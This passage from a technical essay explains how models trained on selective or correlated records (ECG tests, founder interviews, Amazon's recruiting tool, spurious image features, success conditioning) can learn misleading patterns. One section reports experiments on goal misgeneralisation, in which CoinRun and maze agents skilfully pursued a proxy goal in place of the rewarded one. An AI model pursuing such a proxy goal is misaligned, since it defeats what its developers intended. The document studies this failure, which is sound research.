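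The researchers took three existing ECG models and trained them further on 2,157 emergency patients who had undergone the invasive test, to predict whether a patient would then have a stent or bypass operation within ten days. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied them to 42,671 patients from the same hospital whom doctors had not tested. For predicting major cardiac events within 30 days in this group, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, meaning that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer cardiac events.

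Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. Some forms of the syndrome, such as unstable angina, can leave the ECG normal. A patient with a normal ECG will usually get the invasive test only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore likely to be ill, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat a normal one as a sign of illness.

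They tested the explanation in a simulation where the ECG could not reveal 70% of the disease. Doctors tested 90% of patients with the most abnormal ECG. They also tested 90% of patients with the most normal ECG if a separate warning sign was present, but only 5% if it was absent. The simulation's formulas imply these rates of disease:

| | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
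| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that perfectly learned the rates among tested patients would assign a higher risk to a normal ECG than to an abnormal one. This order is wrong for untested patients, among whom the model's AUC was 0.38. The reversal required both selective testing and disease that the ECG could not show.

The researchers tested whether the type of disease mattered in real patients, using data from 18,909 people in Chongqing, China, who had undergone the invasive test. They trained separate models on different diagnoses and applied them to the untested patients at the other hospital. A model for blocked arteries, which often show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.709 for cardiac events, while one for unstable angina had an AUC of 0.310. The share of patients who had a cardiac event rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of blocked-artery scores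 to 30.5% in the highest, but fell from 34.3% to 5.7% as the unstable-angina score rose. A model trained on all forms of the syndrome was barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.517.

These results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. Nobody knows which untested patients had the syndrome, and cardiac events are an imperfect substitute because they can have other causes. The unstable-angina model also did worse than chance among tested patients, with an AUC of 0.402 for the same events, so applying it to untested patients cannot explain all of its failure. Unstable angina, by definition, leaves no detectable damage to the heart muscle, so a model trained to predict it may partly learn to predict the absence of a heart attack.

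A common remedy is to give extra weight in training to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In the simulation, the AUC stayed at 0.378 when the weights used only the ECG. It rose to 0.638 when the weights also used the hidden warning sign, and also when the model was trained only on disease that the ECG could reveal. But a real hospital might not have recorded the signs that made its doctors order a test.

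If developers know some of the factors behind the selection, they may at least be able to estimate how badly a model could do. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) proposes a way to calculate an upper limit on a model's average error in the wider population. The method needs full data on some of the factors that determined who got into the record, and averages and variances for the others. This is less than many methods require, but it still assumes that the record includes every important factor, which would be false if a doctor's unwritten hunch had influenced the selection.

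### Records with no failures

A record may contain only successes, as when an author interviews only founders of thriving companies. If 90% of them get up at five in the morning, we still can't tell whether early risers succeed more often until we know how many failed founders also got up at five. Suppose 100 of 1,000 founders succeeded, and 90 of those 100 were early risers. The table shows how the success rate would vary with the habit under three assumptions about how many of the 900 failed founders were early risers.

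| Early risers among the failures | Success rate of early risers | Success rate of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 9% | 53% |

The same interviews are compatible with a habit that goes with success, one that has no connection with it and one that goes with failure. In odds, which are the number of successes per failure,

odds of success with the habit = overall odds × (share with the habit among successes ÷ share with the habit among failures)

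Interviews with successful founders show only what share of them get up early. Comparing that with the share among failed founders would show whether early risers do better or worse than average, but not whether getting up early helps. A model trained only on successes has no failures to compare either, so it makes the fewest errors on its training data by forecasting success for everyone.

Failures are missing from many business records because failed companies close and their managers move on. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell argues that this makes risky practices look better than they are. Risky practices produce more very good and very bad results, but the companies with very bad results tend to disappear before anyone studies them.

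Suppose 1,000 companies follow a cautious strategy and each makes a profit of $5 million. Another 1,000 take a gamble. Half of them make $15 million each, while the others each lose $10 million and close. The companies that gambled make an average of $2.5 million, half as much as the cautious ones. But a researcher who looks only at the companies still open will find that the gamblers made three times as much as the cautious companies.

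Denrell's argument is theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how many management theories are wrong for this reason. But it does give us reason to be especially suspicious of bold strategies when the evidence comes from survivors. Studying successes is still useful for some purposes, such as ruling out supposed requirements. If 10% of successful founders sleep late, getting up early can't be necessary for success.

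### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's attempt to automate recruitment is probably the best-known case of a company using its own history to judge applicants. Reuters described it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), relying on five people familiar with the project. In 2014, Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The software learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men.

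By 2015, according to Reuters, Amazon had realised that its recruiting software was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club, and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed". Amazon made the software neutral towards those particular terms, but this didn't guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Reuters's sources said the software also often recommended unqualified people for jobs. The company disbanded the team behind it by the start of 2017.

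Reuters did not report what label Amazon's models were trained on. If the label was whether an applicant was hired, the software learned to imitate recruiters, and the data contained no information about how well the rejected applicants would have worked. If the label was job performance, the data had selective labels, because Amazon could observe performance only among people it had hired. The models may even have learned mainly what a typical applicant's résumé looked like. Any of these could have put women at a disadvantage, but each would need a different remedy.

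The software's effect on applicants is also unclear. Reuters's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters gave no figures for the difference in ratings between men and women, and outsiders could not test the software. The case is good evidence that a model trained on a company's past applicants can penalise a word associated with women, but we can't tell from it how large the effect was or which past decisions produced it.

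## Why do learning algorithms use features that only accompany success?

A model can depend on features that only accompany success even when the record it is trained on is accurate and no past decision has distorted it. Sometimes these features give the most accurate forecasts available, and more data would not change that. In other cases a causal feature would have been enough, but training still leads the model to rely on a spurious one.

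### When the correlate adds information

In a constructed example, an employer wants to predict applicants' success, which equals their skill S, with mean 0 and variance 1. A test gives a score T = S + e, where the error e has variance 1. The employer also rates the polish of each CV as C = S + u, where the error u has variance 0.25. Polish doesn't cause skill but tracks it closely. The two errors are unrelated to skill and to each other.

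With unlimited data, training finds the weights a and b that minimise the average squared error of the forecast aT + bC:

E(S − aT − bC)² = (1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.25b²

At the minimum, 1 − a − b equals both a and 0.25b, so b = 4a. This gives a = 1/6, b = 2/3, and an error of 1/6, or about 0.17. If all the quantities follow normal distributions, no other formula has a smaller error. Polish gets four times the weight of the test because its error variance is a quarter as large, and the calculation is the same whether or not polish causes success.

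Now suppose applicants start using CV-writing services, so that polish varies as much as before but has nothing to do with skill. The error of the trained model becomes

(5/6)² + (1/6)² + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 1.28

| Forecast | Error while polish tracks skill | Error after the link breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Test and polish, as trained | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Test alone, with its best weight of 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
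| The same forecast for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model now does worse than if it ignored both the test and polish. Deleting polish from the formula would help only partly, because training set the test's weight for use alongside polish. The error would be 0.72, compared with 0.50 if the weight suited the test alone.

The training algorithm did what the employer asked, which was to minimize error on the recorded cases. Using polish could even be the right choice. If the link between polish and success breaks for fewer than 30% of future applicants, the model trained on both polish and the test still has a lower average error than the test alone. But the employer can't learn from the record how likely the link is to break.

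D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem a structural failure. They cite a model for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious patches. A doctor may have drawn the marks because of something the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use them. The marks would be missing if the model were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

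### Simple features come first

The model gave weight to polish because polish added information that the test lacked. But around 2020, researchers found that neural networks often relied on spurious features even when a causal feature determined the label by itself, which missing information can't explain. One explanation was simplicity bias, the tendency of common training methods to find simple rules rather than complex ones.

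*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece. If one class has middling values and the other has values at both extremes, the boundary needs two.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. If a feature is high for one class and low for the other, nearly every example changes its weights in the same direction, so they grow from the first step. If one class has both the highest and the lowest values of a feature, the changes from those values nearly cancel at first. By the time the network could learn to use this second kind of feature, the simpler one may have removed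 most of the error, leaving little to drive further change. Shah and colleagues proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, even though both features predicted the label perfectly.

They also tested larger networks on pictures of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. A network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy, but four common types of network trained on the whole pictures relied entirely on the digits. Randomly swapping the vehicles did not change their outputs, while randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

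Neural networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict better. In another experiment, a simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 complex features could give 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new cases of the same kind. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Simplicity bias can therefore make a model less accurate even if conditions never change, whereas the employer's model lost accuracy only after the link broke.

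Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly synthetic pictures because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. In real photographs, it is harder to say where one feature ends and another begins, or which is simpler.

### What newer theory adds about simplicity

Recent theory shows that, in simplified models, training can favour a spurious feature over the true one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small network trained on data whose label depends on whether two inputs differ. No straight boundary can express that rule, but the data also contain a spurious feature that is linearly related to the label. This feature competes with the true rule during training and eventually suppresses it. *Mitigating Spurious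 Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for another simplified model that if a spurious feature is common and strong enough, the network learns it faster than the causal feature early in training.

The amount of training data can change which features a learning algorithm uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule plus whatever information the rule leaves out. A complex rule takes longer to state, but that extra length is fixed, while the information it saves grows with each case it covers.

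Suppose a shortcut that gets 90% of labels right takes 20 bits to state, and a complex rule that gets them all right takes 500. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per case. The shortcut therefore gives the shorter total description up to about 1,020 cases, and the complex rule does after that. On a partly synthetic test, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts. But if the shortcut is right in every training case, more data of the same kind will never favour the complex rule.

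This makes the 95% experiment harder to interpret. According to the theory, networks should switch to the complex features given enough data. Shah and colleagues' networks did not switch, even though they had enough data to learn the complex features when the simple one was absent. Perhaps they needed more data to make the switch worthwhile, or perhaps gradient descent got stuck on the simple feature.

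The training method can also affect the order in which a model learns features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, a newer method. In a simple two-layer network, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, while the idealised Muon learns them all at the same speed. Muon can still learn spurious features, because they can be among those patterns.

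It is also unclear whether networks favour simplicity itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, reviews evidence that networks pick up differences between class averages before subtler statistics. But it raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns in nature or in our datasets happen to be simple. If so, a network could be as likely to learn a complicated but very common correlate as a simple one. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a remedy and reports that its researchers knew of no existing generic solution.

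### Hard cases and rare exceptions

A preference for simple features can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which the causal feature has a simple boundary and determines the label, while the spurious feature is only partly reliable. Even linear classifiers, which just add up weighted features, relied on the spurious one. The researchers traced this to two imbalances in the data, called geometric and statistical skews.

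A made-up set of animal pictures illustrates a geometric skew. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Each picture has a background value, which is 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and a shape value, which is positive for every cow and negative for every camel. A classifier could get every picture right from shape alone. Some animals are hard to make out, with shape values of only 0.1 or −0.1, and all of these stand on their usual background. The few animals on the other background are all clear, with shape values of 1 or −1.

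If a linear classifier can separate all its training cases, long training by gradient descent brings it close to the solution with the smallest weights that score every case at least 1 on the correct side. Using shape alone takes a weight of 10, since 10 × 0.1 = 1. A classifier with weight w on shape and v on background needs only

0.1w + v ≥ 1, for a hard animal on its usual background

w − v ≥ 1, for a clear animal on the other background

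The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 1.82 and v = 0.82. This classifier gets every training picture right, but it would mistake a hard-to-see cow on sand for a camel, because the cow's score would be 0.1 × 1.82 − 0.82 = −0.64.

The example depends on the exceptions being easier to separate than the whole dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in standard collections of pictures, where separating more pictures took larger weights. They suspect that bigger samples contain harder cases. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the exceptions from shape alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. In the tasks they studied, the weight v on the background satisfies

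1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the background gets a weight of at least 0.8. If the exceptions are about as hard to separate as the whole set, r is close to 1 and v must be close to zero. The proof covers linear classifiers, but the researchers saw a similar failure in a deep network. They added a coloured line to each photograph, and during training the colour tended to match the class. The network's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more when the colours stopped matching.

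A statistical skew can lead a classifier to rely on the background even when every animal is easy to see. Suppose that every shape value is 1 or −1, and the background matches the animal in 90% of the pictures. The classifier with the smallest weights now ignores the background, but training takes a very long time to reach it. At the start, every picture has the same error, so each one changes the weights by the same amount. Every picture increases the weight on shape, while 90% increase the weight on background and 10% decrease it. The weight on background therefore starts to grow at 0.8 times the rate of the weight on shape.

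As the classifier improves, its errors shrink, and so do the training steps that could correct its reliance on background. If error is measured as e to the power of minus the score on the correct side, which is a standard choice, and the steps are infinitely small, the weight on background settles at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.1, while the weight on shape grows with the logarithm of training time. Background therefore matters less relative to shape over time, but reducing its weight from a tenth of shape's to a twentieth takes about 59,000 times as much training.

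To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of pictures and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then built a second dataset by repeating the pictures in which the feature and label agreed until those pictures outnumbered the rest ten to one. Repeating pictures adds no hard cases, so it can't create a geometric skew. Yet networks trained on the second dataset did worse than those trained on the first when the researchers changed the spurious feature at test time, both with handwritten digits and with photographs.

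For linear classifiers on these easy tasks, the researchers prove that the spurious feature has no lasting influence if both skews are absent. They add that harder tasks have other causes, so fixing one cause may leave the others in place.

### Larger models and memorised exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that a larger model can rely more on spurious features than a smaller one, even though the larger model has more room to learn causal features. They trained models of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour correlates with gender, and to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the type of bird correlates with the background. They gave extra weight in training to rare groups, such as blond men, so that every group counted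 equally.

Larger hair-colour models had lower average error on new pictures. But error on the group where each model did worst rose from 25.6% for the smallest model to over 60% for the largest ones, which made no mistakes on the training pictures. For birds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training pictures had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%.

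The researchers argue that a large model can memorise pictures that don't fit its rule, and that training favours rules that leave fewer pictures to memorise. Suppose the background matches the bird in 950 of 1,000 pictures, but the bird's shape is clear enough to identify it in only 800. A model that uses the background has to memorise 50 pictures, and one that uses shape has to memorise 200. Training therefore favours the background, but memorising those 50 pictures doesn't help the model identify new waterbirds on land.

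A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so if it used the background, it would make many errors on the rare groups, and those errors count heavily because of the extra weight. A large model can avoid them by memorising the exceptions, and once it classifies every training picture correctly, the extra weight has little effect on which rule it learns.

Large models are not always worse. In simulations with groups of equal size, models large enough to fit all the data did better on the worst group than any smaller model. In the photograph experiments, the larger models lost the benefit of the extra weight on rare groups, but without that weight, models of every size did badly on their worst group.

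*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) explains how size can matter in ordinary training, starting with linear regression. When the label depends only on causal features plus noise and there are more cases than features, the fitted model on average does not rely on the spurious features at all, however strongly they correlate with the causal ones.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers add to stop a model from fitting noise, can lead a model to use features that only accompany success. A penalty on squared weights is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one, so it shifts some weight onto correlated features. Suppose the label equals a causal feature with a variance of 1, and a spurious feature with the same variance has a correlation of 0.8 with the causal one. The weights on the causal and spurious features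 are 1 and 0 without a penalty, and 0.81 and 0.14 with a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights.

Developers usually choose the penalty that gives the lowest error on held-back cases. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, this choice makes the model rely on spurious features, and a slightly larger penalty would make it rely on them more. They also show that a type of very large model behaves like a linear model with a penalty, even if its developers add none, because its size has a similar effect.

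Their result doesn't directly test the memorisation theory, since they did not give extra weight to rare groups. But both accounts, like the geometric skew, depend on a preference for small weights. That preference often helps a model predict new cases of the same kind, so removing it can make those predictions worse.

### When many models fit equally well

Chance can also partly determine which features a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on cases held back from training but behave differently elsewhere. The developer gets one of these models, and the usual test on held-back cases gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

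People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so it is hard to tell which variant affects a trait and which only accompanies the one that does. Researchers building genetic risk scores often group such variants and pick one from each group. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 models of eye pressure that differed only in these picks. The models were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds. The correlation between a model's accuracy for the British group and its accuracy for the others was only 0.135, so choosing the best model for the British group would hardly help the others.

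Changing only the random numbers used in training can change which features a neural network relies on. In one study, researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The versions differed only in these random numbers, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then tested them on sentences where the pronoun could refer to someone described by profession, and compared each version's preference for "he" or "she" with the share of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across versions, although the sentences contained enough information to answer without using gender stereotypes.

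Image classifiers varied in a similar way. Fifty networks with different random starting points had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Networks trained on far more data were more accurate on the pixelated photographs, but their accuracy still varied more on those than on ordinary ones.

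Repeating the training can therefore reveal a problem that a single test score doesn't show. If a model's behaviour on unusual cases changes from run to run, the training data did not determine that behaviour. Consistent behaviour doesn't prove that the data determined it, because the consistency may come from the training method. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, all four networks relied on the digits, although using the vehicles could have given nearly the same accuracy.

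D'Amour and colleagues conclude that if many models fit the record equally well, developers may be able to find one that relies on better features without losing accuracy on ordinary cases. The employer in the first example can't do this while polish still accompanies skill, because ignoring polish would raise the error from 0.17 to 0.50.

### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity can affect agents, which are programs that learn to take actions. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it try actions and making those that lead to reward more likely. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that learned to pursue something other than the reward and kept pursuing it skilfully when conditions changed.

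A well-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The layout varied from level to level, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a series of moves. But during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so going for the coin and going to the end of the level earned the same reward.

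The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it usually ran past the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent would have died or got stuck. This is not a case of label bias, because the reward used in training was correct and the agent would have scored badly on it.

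The agent's behavior fits the description "going to the end", but it might also fit others, such as "heading for the wall". To check, the researchers made the end wall passable. The agent went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

The agent also had a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward and guided the training of the part that chose actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and they did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Even if a critic learned the right goal, the part choosing actions might learn another one.

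Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that simply moved right would usually miss the reward in those levels, so it would earn less overall than an agent that went for the coin, which would get the reward in every level.

A little variation in the training data doesn't always stop an agent from relying on a feature that only accompanies success. In one experiment, an agent trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner after the researchers moved the cheese. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner brought them near the cheese.

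A few exceptions in the training data also reduce a model's reliance on a correlate less when the correlate carries information that the causal features lack. If polish were unrelated to skill for 2% of the applicants in the employer's training data, its best weight would fall only from 0.67 to 0.64. The employer's test is too noisy to replace polish, and a few exceptions don't make the test more accurate. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin fully determined the reward, so an agent that used the coin didn't need the shortcut.

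## What does imitating past successes optimise?

The CoinRun agent learned by trying actions and earning rewards. Such trials can be slow, expensive or dangerous, and a record of what people or machines did may already exist. A simple way to use the record is to throw out the failures and copy the rest. For example, a robotics team can keep the attempts in which a robot arm picked up an object and train a new model to move the arm in the same way.

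A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the behaviour policy is the one that produced the record. Success conditioning means keeping the attempts that ended well and training a model to imitate the actions in them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same idea under many names, including fine-tuning a language model on its correct answers. Decision Transformers use a closely related method. They learn which actions went with each level of total reward, and the user then asks for a high level.

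Success conditioning doesn't estimate how good an action is or search for a better policy, so it isn't obvious what, if anything, it improves.

### Each action's probability grows with its success rate

Let π₀(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the success rate after it does so, and V(s) the success rate across all the actions it takes in s. With enough data, a model trained on the successes learns how often each action occurred in situation s among episodes that succeeded. By Bayes' rule, this is

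π₊(a | s) = P(a and success | s) / P(success | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

The new probability of an action is its old probability times its success rate, divided by the average success rate. An action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely.

In Russo's simplest example, one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time and so succeeds 50% of the time. Success conditioning raises the probability of the better action from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.505/0.5, or 0.505. The new success rate is

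0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005

Always choosing the better action would give a success rate of 0.505, so one round of imitation achieves only 1% of the possible improvement. A learner with enough data could have compared the two actions' success rates and achieved all of it.

It helps to repeat the process, with each round imitating the successes of the previous round's policy. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, for a broad class of problems, the success rate then approaches the best that any policy could achieve using only actions the original policy sometimes took. This can take many rounds when the actions are almost equally likely to succeed. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505/0.495, so its probability would take 230 rounds to reach 99%. The proof also assumes exact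 success rates, whereas a real learner would have to estimate them from a limited number of episodes.

### Why exact success conditioning does no harm

For a task with a single step, a short calculation shows why the new policy can't be worse. Its success rate is the average of Q under the new probabilities:

Σ π₀(a) × (Q(a)/V) × Q(a) = V + Var(Q)/V

Var(Q) is the variance of the actions' success rates under the old policy. A variance is never negative, so the success rate never falls. It stays the same only if all the actions the old policy takes succeed equally often.

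Dividing the gain by V gives the relative improvement, Var(Q)/V². Russo calls this quantity action-influence, because it measures how much the choice of action affects success. It also equals the distance between the old and new policies, if we measure distance by the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ (π₊(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

In the example, the relative improvement (0.00005/0.5), the action-influence (0.005²/0.5²) and the χ² divergence (2 × 0.005²/0.5) all equal 0.0001.

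Russo proves that the three quantities are also equal in every situation in a task with many steps. Here, improvement means the relative gain from following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one. Following the new policy throughout gains at least as much.

Russo shows that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem. Trust-region methods look for the policy with the largest estimated gain within a set distance of the old one. They limit the distance because the estimates come from the old policy's data and become less reliable further away. In success conditioning, the distance is χ² divergence and the limit is the total action-influence. The developer chooses the limit in most trust-region methods, but here the record determines it.

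Because χ² divides by the old probability, shifting weight to a rare action uses up a lot of the permitted distance. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action once in 1,000 attempts, and that action always succeeds while everything else succeeds 10% of the time. Success conditioning would raise the action's probability from 0.1% to only about 1%. An action that the behaviour policy never took would stay at zero, however good it was.

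*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the same training in another way, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let u be how many times more likely an episode is under the new policy than under the old one. Averaging over the old policy's episodes, the new policy's success rate is E(u × R). Since u is always at least 1 + log u,

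E(u × R) ≥ E((1 + log u) × R)

Training on the successes maximises the right-hand side, which is a lower bound on the success rate. If the policy doesn't change, u is 1 and both sides equal the old success rate. The maximum of the right-hand side is therefore at least the old success rate, and so is the new policy's success rate. But as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes, the bound loosens as the model moves away from the old policy. At u = 5, for instance, 1 + log u is only 2.6.

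A trained model only approximates π₊. Russo shows that if each action has a fixed result, the approximation changes the success rate by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the model's excess prediction error on the successful episodes. An excess error of 0.02 could therefore lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points, which is far more than the gain in the example with two actions. The guarantee is most useful when the choice of action greatly affects the success rate.

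Earlier researchers judged the method less favourably because they asked whether it finds the best policy. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a general example, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the behaviour policy chooses the good one only 10% of the time. Conditioning on success makes the two actions equally likely. This raises the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always choosing the good action would raise it to 90%.

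### Thresholds that select lucky actions

The guarantee applies to whatever the record counts as success. Many outcomes are amounts, such as a profit or a game score, so developers have to decide which amounts count as success. Russo describes a faithful way to do this, in which a result of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as a success with probability 0.7. The success rate then equals the average result, so raising the success rate also raises the average.

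More often, developers count only results above some threshold, or ask the model for a particular high total. Either choice creates a proxy label, and a policy can score better on that label while its average result gets worse.

In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives 0.9, while the other gives 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy chooses each half the time, for an average of 0.5. Under the faithful rule, success conditioning would choose the first action 90% of the time and average 0.82. If only a result of 1 counts as success, the first action never succeeds, so the new policy always chooses the second and its average falls to 0.1.

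Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) warn in *You Can't Count on Luck* that asking a model for a desired total reward and taking the action it predicts can fail dramatically when chance affects results. For example, a model that copies the actions of winning gamblers won't reliably win, because it can't reproduce their luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a policy as selecting actions with a high upper tail of results rather than a high average.

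Russo gives a formula for how much a proxy criterion helps or hurts. In any situation,

gain from the proxy ÷ gain from the faithful criterion = √(proxy's action-influence ÷ true action-influence) × alignment

Both gains are measured in the true objective. Alignment is the correlation, across the behaviour policy's actions, between success by the proxy and success by the faithful criterion. In the gambling example, the action-influence is 1 for the proxy and 0.64 for the faithful criterion, so the square root of their ratio is 1.25. Alignment is −1, because the action with the higher average has the lower chance of reaching 1. Using the proxy therefore lowers the true objective by 0.4, which is 1.25 times the 0.32 that using the faithful criterion would have gained.

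By the same formula, a proxy can do better than the faithful criterion if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply, because the greater action-influence can outweigh some loss of alignment. Russo illustrates both effects with 100 options, which the behaviour policy chooses equally often. Ninety-nine average 0.5 but usually give results near 0 or 1. The other averages 0.9 and reliably gives results close to that.

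For simplicity, suppose the 99 volatile options all have the same spread, taken from the middle of Russo's range. The table shows one round of success conditioning under three rules.

| What counts as success | Success rate of the reliable option | Success rate of each volatile option | New probability of the reliable option | New average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rule | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
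| Result above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Result above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The old policy chose the reliable option 1% of the time and averaged 0.504. With a threshold of 0.8, the new policy improves on that average by more than twice as much as the faithful rule does, because the reliable option nearly always passes while the volatile options mostly fail. With a threshold of 0.99, the volatile options pass more often than the reliable one, and the new policy is worse than the old one. In Russo's version, where the volatile options differ from one another, the average also rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

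A developer who only looked at how many episodes passed the threshold would not notice the problem, because the pass rate rises in all three rows, as guaranteed. The developer would also need to check the average result.

If chance plays almost no part, asking for a high total is much safer. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with the right target, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

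ε × (1/α + 3) × H²

Here ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of past episodes that reached the target, and H is the number of steps. In a game of 10 steps worth up to one point each, with ε at 0.001 and α at 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.3 points out of 10. The limit becomes useless if very few past episodes reached the target. Unlike some other learning methods, the method can't, in general, combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another.

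*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) tries to separate what an agent controls from what it doesn't. Its method conditions the policy on a learned summary of how the episode unfolds, rather than on a desired total reward.

### Copying successes at several tasks

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which imitating successes makes performance about 13% worse. This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, because the method in the example handles several tasks at once and treats a failure at one task as a success at another.

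A constructed example shows what goes wrong. A robot throws a ball at one of two bins, and each bin is the target half the time. A left throw lands in the left bin 70% of the time and in the right bin 30% of the time, while a right throw does the opposite. The robot already chooses the suitable throw 90% of the time, so it hits the target with a probability of

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

Now the developers label each throw with the bin it landed in, whichever bin was the target. This is attractive because every throw becomes a successful example of hitting some bin. They then train a model to imitate the throws that landed in the requested bin. Half of all throws were left throws, and these account for 70% of the balls in the left bin. When asked for the left bin, the new model therefore throws left 70% of the time, compared with 90% before. Its success rate is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or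 58%.

Eysenbach and colleagues explain this as two steps. The averaging step pools the actions the robot took across all tasks. The improvement step then favours the pooled actions that lead to the requested outcome.

| Policy when someone asks for a bin | Probability of the suitable throw | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
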